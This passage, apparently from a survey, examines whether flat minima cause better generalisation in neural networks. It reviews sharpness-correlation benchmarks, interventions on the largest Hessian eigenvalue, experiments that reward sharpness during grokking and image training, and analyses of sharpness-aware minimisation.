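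Nakai and colleagues computed Ψ for 40 measures on three kinds of convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They varied the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay, and in one architecture also depth and width. They compared the gap on clean test images with the gap on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C. The corruptions change the inputs but not the task or the labels, so this is a controlled covariate shift.

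Sharpness measures have the four highest scores on clean images, averaged over the architectures. A sharpness measure also ranks first on corrupted images, with a Ψ of 0.21, just ahead of two measures of how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. Even with that score, it orders only about 60% of pairs correctly. As a family, the sharpness measures rank first on clean images in two of the three architectures, and second or third on corrupted images in all three.

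The next table shows how much individual results differ from the averages. Each cell gives the value for the clean gap, followed by the value for the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images.

| Measure | Only learning rate varies | Only weight decay varies | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue, λmax | 0.32 / 0.23 | −0.23 / 0.20 | 0.03 / 0.17 |
| Trace | 0.32 / 0.23 | −0.24 / 0.20 | 0.03 / 0.17 |
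| Loss rise after one gradient step of length ρ | 0.33 / 0.25 | −0.13 / 0.23 | 0.13 / 0.19 |
| Largest loss rise under noise scaled to each weight | 0.40 / 0.27 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.17 |
| Loss rise under noise, times distance from the initial weights | 0.34 / 0.28 | 0.16 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.21 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | −0.21 / −0.17 | 0.19 / −0.24 | −0.15 / −0.14 |

Among networks that differ only in weight decay, λmax correlates negatively with the clean gap and positively with the corrupted gap. Scaling the noise to the size of each weight makes the correlation with the clean gap positive, as Kwon and colleagues found for adaptive sharpness. The coordinates used to measure sharpness therefore explain part of the pattern.

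They do not explain all of it. λmax has a correlation of −0.09 with the drop from clean test accuracy to corrupted accuracy when the learning rate varies, and 0.28 when weight decay varies. With weight-scaled noise, both correlations are close to zero. The sign of the correlation for λmax therefore depends on which setting varies and which outcome is measured, as expected if each setting affects sharpness and error differently.

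Sharpness still had some practical use. Nakai and colleagues used each measure to pick one network from each of 26 sets, aiming for the smallest gap on corrupted or perturbed images. On a scale from 0 for the best available network to 1 for the worst, the measure in the fifth row of the table scored 0.13, accuracy on clean validation images 0.18 and random choice 0.39. The uncertainty intervals for that measure and clean accuracy overlap. The comparison covers only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, and the benchmark includes no transformers, for which the negative correlations were most common.

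### Changing the largest eigenvalue through training

Even a granulated τ cannot rule out confounding, because the one hyperparameter that varies may affect sharpness and the generalisation gap separately. Making a network flatter by some other means would improve its generalisation only if lower sharpness itself narrows the gap.

A clean experiment would change sharpness and nothing else. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network does this for ordinary sharpness, but test error stays the same because the function does not change. A sharpness measure that is the same for all equivalent networks can change only if the function changes, and then many other properties change too. Researchers therefore have to alter sharpness in several ways and check whether test error changes with it each time.

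Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (2022), used five training interventions. In most of their experiments they trained VGG-11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation. For dropout they used a small fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. They stopped every run at 99% training accuracy, which limits differences in how well the networks fit the training data.

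| Change | λmax | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, batches of 100 | Falls | Rises |
| Higher learning rate, batches of 5,000 | Falls | Levels off |
| Larger batches and learning rate in the same ratio | Falls | About the same |
| Larger SAM radius, batches of 100 | Falls | Rises |
| Larger SAM radius, batches of 5,000 | Falls | Falls slightly |
| Dropout probability up to 0.2 | Falls | Rises slightly |
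| Much higher dropout probability | Falls further | Falls |
| Batch normalisation added | About the same | Lower at small learning rates, higher at large ones |

With small batches, the results for the learning rate and SAM fit the view that flatter networks generalise better. With batches of 5,000, λmax settles near the stability threshold 2/η, so a higher learning rate η still makes the network flatter, but beyond some point accuracy stops improving. The pattern changes gradually as the batch size rises from 100 to 50,000, and with the largest batches a higher learning rate sometimes reduces accuracy.

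Kaur and colleagues compared small-batch and large-batch runs with similar λmax to test whether a low λmax helps only below a threshold that large-batch runs never reach. The small-batch networks were much more accurate, so batch size must also affect accuracy in ways that do not involve λmax.

The experiments in the third row of the table separate λmax from gradient noise. In one series, Kaur and colleagues trained with batches of 100, 200 and 500 and learning rates of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.025, keeping the batch size at 20,000 times the learning rate. Accuracy stayed about the same, while λmax fell as the learning rate rose. The same happened in a 32-layer ResNet without batch normalisation. In these runs, accuracy depended on the ratio of batch size to learning rate, which governs the amount of noise in training, and λmax depended on the learning rate. This fits Andriushchenko and colleagues'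 suggestion that large learning rates help through noise.

The dropout result is weaker evidence against flatness, because very high dropout may do harm in some other way that outweighs a real benefit from lower λmax. The batch normalisation result is also weaker evidence, because batch normalisation changes much more than curvature. It also leaves the scale of many weights arbitrary, which makes λmax less meaningful. SAM's failure with large batches has an exception. In VGG-11 with batch normalisation, SAM improved accuracy at both batch sizes, although this experiment had only one run per setting.

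Kaur and colleagues limit their conclusion to λmax and say that it may not hold for the trace. They did not use adaptive sharpness or normalise the logits, and two networks with 99% training accuracy can still differ in confidence. Someone who attributes the sign changes to the choice of coordinates could therefore ask for the same experiments with a corrected measure.

### Rewarding sharpness during grokking and image training

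In grokking, a network's accuracy on new examples can rise suddenly tens or hundreds of thousands of steps after the network has learned its training set. Alethea Power and colleagues first described this in 2022, in small networks trained on tasks such as modular arithmetic. The delay between memorisation and generalisation offers a different way to look for a cause.

In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025), Ting Han and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on half the examples in such a task. They measured relative flatness, which is high when the minimum is sharp. It stayed high during memorisation and fell steeply around the time generalisation began. Neural collapse, in which the features of each class gather around a single point, began during memorisation. The timing is consistent with flatness causing generalisation, but a network might also become flat because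 it has started to generalise.

Han and colleagues therefore trained networks to stay sharp by rewarding B, the upper bound on relative flatness discussed earlier:

training loss = cross-entropy − λB, with B = ‖W‖² ‖h‖² (1 − ‖p‖²)

Here W is the matrix of output weights, h is the feature vector, p is the vector of predicted probabilities, and λ is the strength of the reward (not an eigenvalue). The two terms conflict because cross-entropy rewards confident predictions, while B is large only when predictions are uncertain. To keep training stable, Han and colleagues fixed the length of h at 1 and capped ‖W‖ (at 50 for CIFAR-10).

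The sharpened networks still reached about 100% training accuracy but did worse on new data. SST-5 is a five-class sentiment task, and ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The last column gives the highest possible value of B, calculated from the cap and the number of classes.

| Model and data | Validation accuracy, ordinary / sharpened (%) | B when sharpened | Highest possible B |
|---|---|---|---|
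| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 78 / 60 | 2,210 | 2,250 |
| ViT, ImageNet-100 | 43 / 38 | 22,213 | 22,275 |
| TinyBERT, SST-5 | 44 / 38 | over 700 | 720 |
| DistilGPT2, SST-5 | 45 / 37 | over 600 | 720 |

B reaches its maximum only if the network gives every class the same probability. The first three networks came within about 3% of that maximum, so their confidence must have been very low even on training examples that they classified correctly. Han and colleagues softened the probabilities when they computed B. Allowing for that, the CIFAR-10 network gave the correct class a probability of at most about 0.42 on a typical training image. Rewarding B removed most of the network's confidence, which could itself have made predictions on new images less reliable.

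When Han and colleagues removed the reward halfway through training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 returned to about 78% and B fell to 1.9. But they also raised the learning rate tenfold at that point, began decaying it and added weight decay. These changes often improve generalisation on their own, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of flatness.

Their own additional runs count against necessity, because a necessary condition should have no exceptions. With the reward reduced to a tenth of its strength, the CIFAR-10 network stayed sharp by the same measure, but its accuracy was only slightly below 78%. With a weight cap of 20 instead of 50, B also stayed high for that cap, and accuracy was about 75%. The augmented networks of Mason-Williams and colleagues are another exception, with high relative flatness and better accuracy than their matched baselines.

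Opazo checked whether the intervention produces grokking-like delays, and on CIFAR-10 it did not do so consistently. Three of the five networks memorised the training data without falling ten points behind on test images, and the other two fell ten points behind without memorising. For modular addition, Opazo had set a minimum delay of 3,000 steps in advance. None of the runs that eventually generalised were that late, and three had not generalised by step 100,000. Opazo concludes that whether exact relative flatness is necessary remains open. The experiments show that rewarding B can suppress generalisation in these settings, a much narrower result than the original paper's title suggests.

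Han and colleagues also report that encouraging flatness brings no substantial improvement, but this is not strong evidence against flatness. Jiang and colleagues warn that an optimiser may already reduce a measure without an explicit penalty, in which case adding one would change little.

### SAM and the cause of better generalisation

SAM can improve a network even in a collection where sharper networks tend to have lower error. Suppose SAM cuts one network's sharpness from 3 to 1 and its test error from 8% to 6%. In a second network, trained with weight decay, it cuts sharpness from 7 to 5 and error from 5% to 3%. SAM helps both networks, yet τ across the four results is −0.33, because weight decay makes networks sharper and more accurate here. A correlation across models mixes the effects of everything that differs between them, whereas comparing the same network trained with and without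 SAM isolates SAM's effect.

For the same reason, the negative correlations among vision transformers are not evidence against using SAM. SAM's success doesn't show that flatness caused the improvement either, because SAM also changes the gradients at every step and the path the weights take.

*Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* compares three methods that one could derive from the PAC-Bayes bound behind SAM. One minimises the average loss under random perturbations, another the worst loss on the whole training set, and the third the worst loss on each group of 128 examples. At a given radius these losses come in a fixed order:

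average over random perturbations ≤ worst case for the whole set ≤ average of the worst cases for the groups

The second inequality holds because each group can have its own worst perturbation. The bound is therefore loosest for the method that uses groups of 128, yet only that method substantially improved generalisation. The paper also found that flatter minima, measured on small groups of examples, did not always generalise better. It suggests that some other quantity is responsible and correlates with sharpness only in some cases.

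Other experiments separate SAM's benefit from flatness. Kaur and colleagues found that SAM lowered λmax without improving accuracy when batches were large. In matched-seed experiments, Mason-Williams and colleagues found that SAM often improved accuracy while making networks sharper. Wen and colleagues found that networks trained with SAM could generalise almost perfectly even when an equally flat solution that memorised the training data existed, and concluded that low sharpness may not be the only source of SAM's benefit.

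Theory does not guarantee that seeking flatness helps in general. For smooth convex losses, Schliserman and colleagues derived upper bounds on the loss of SAM and a related method on new data. These bounds contain a dominant term that is absent from the bounds for ordinary gradient descent, and the paper constructs worst cases that nearly match it.
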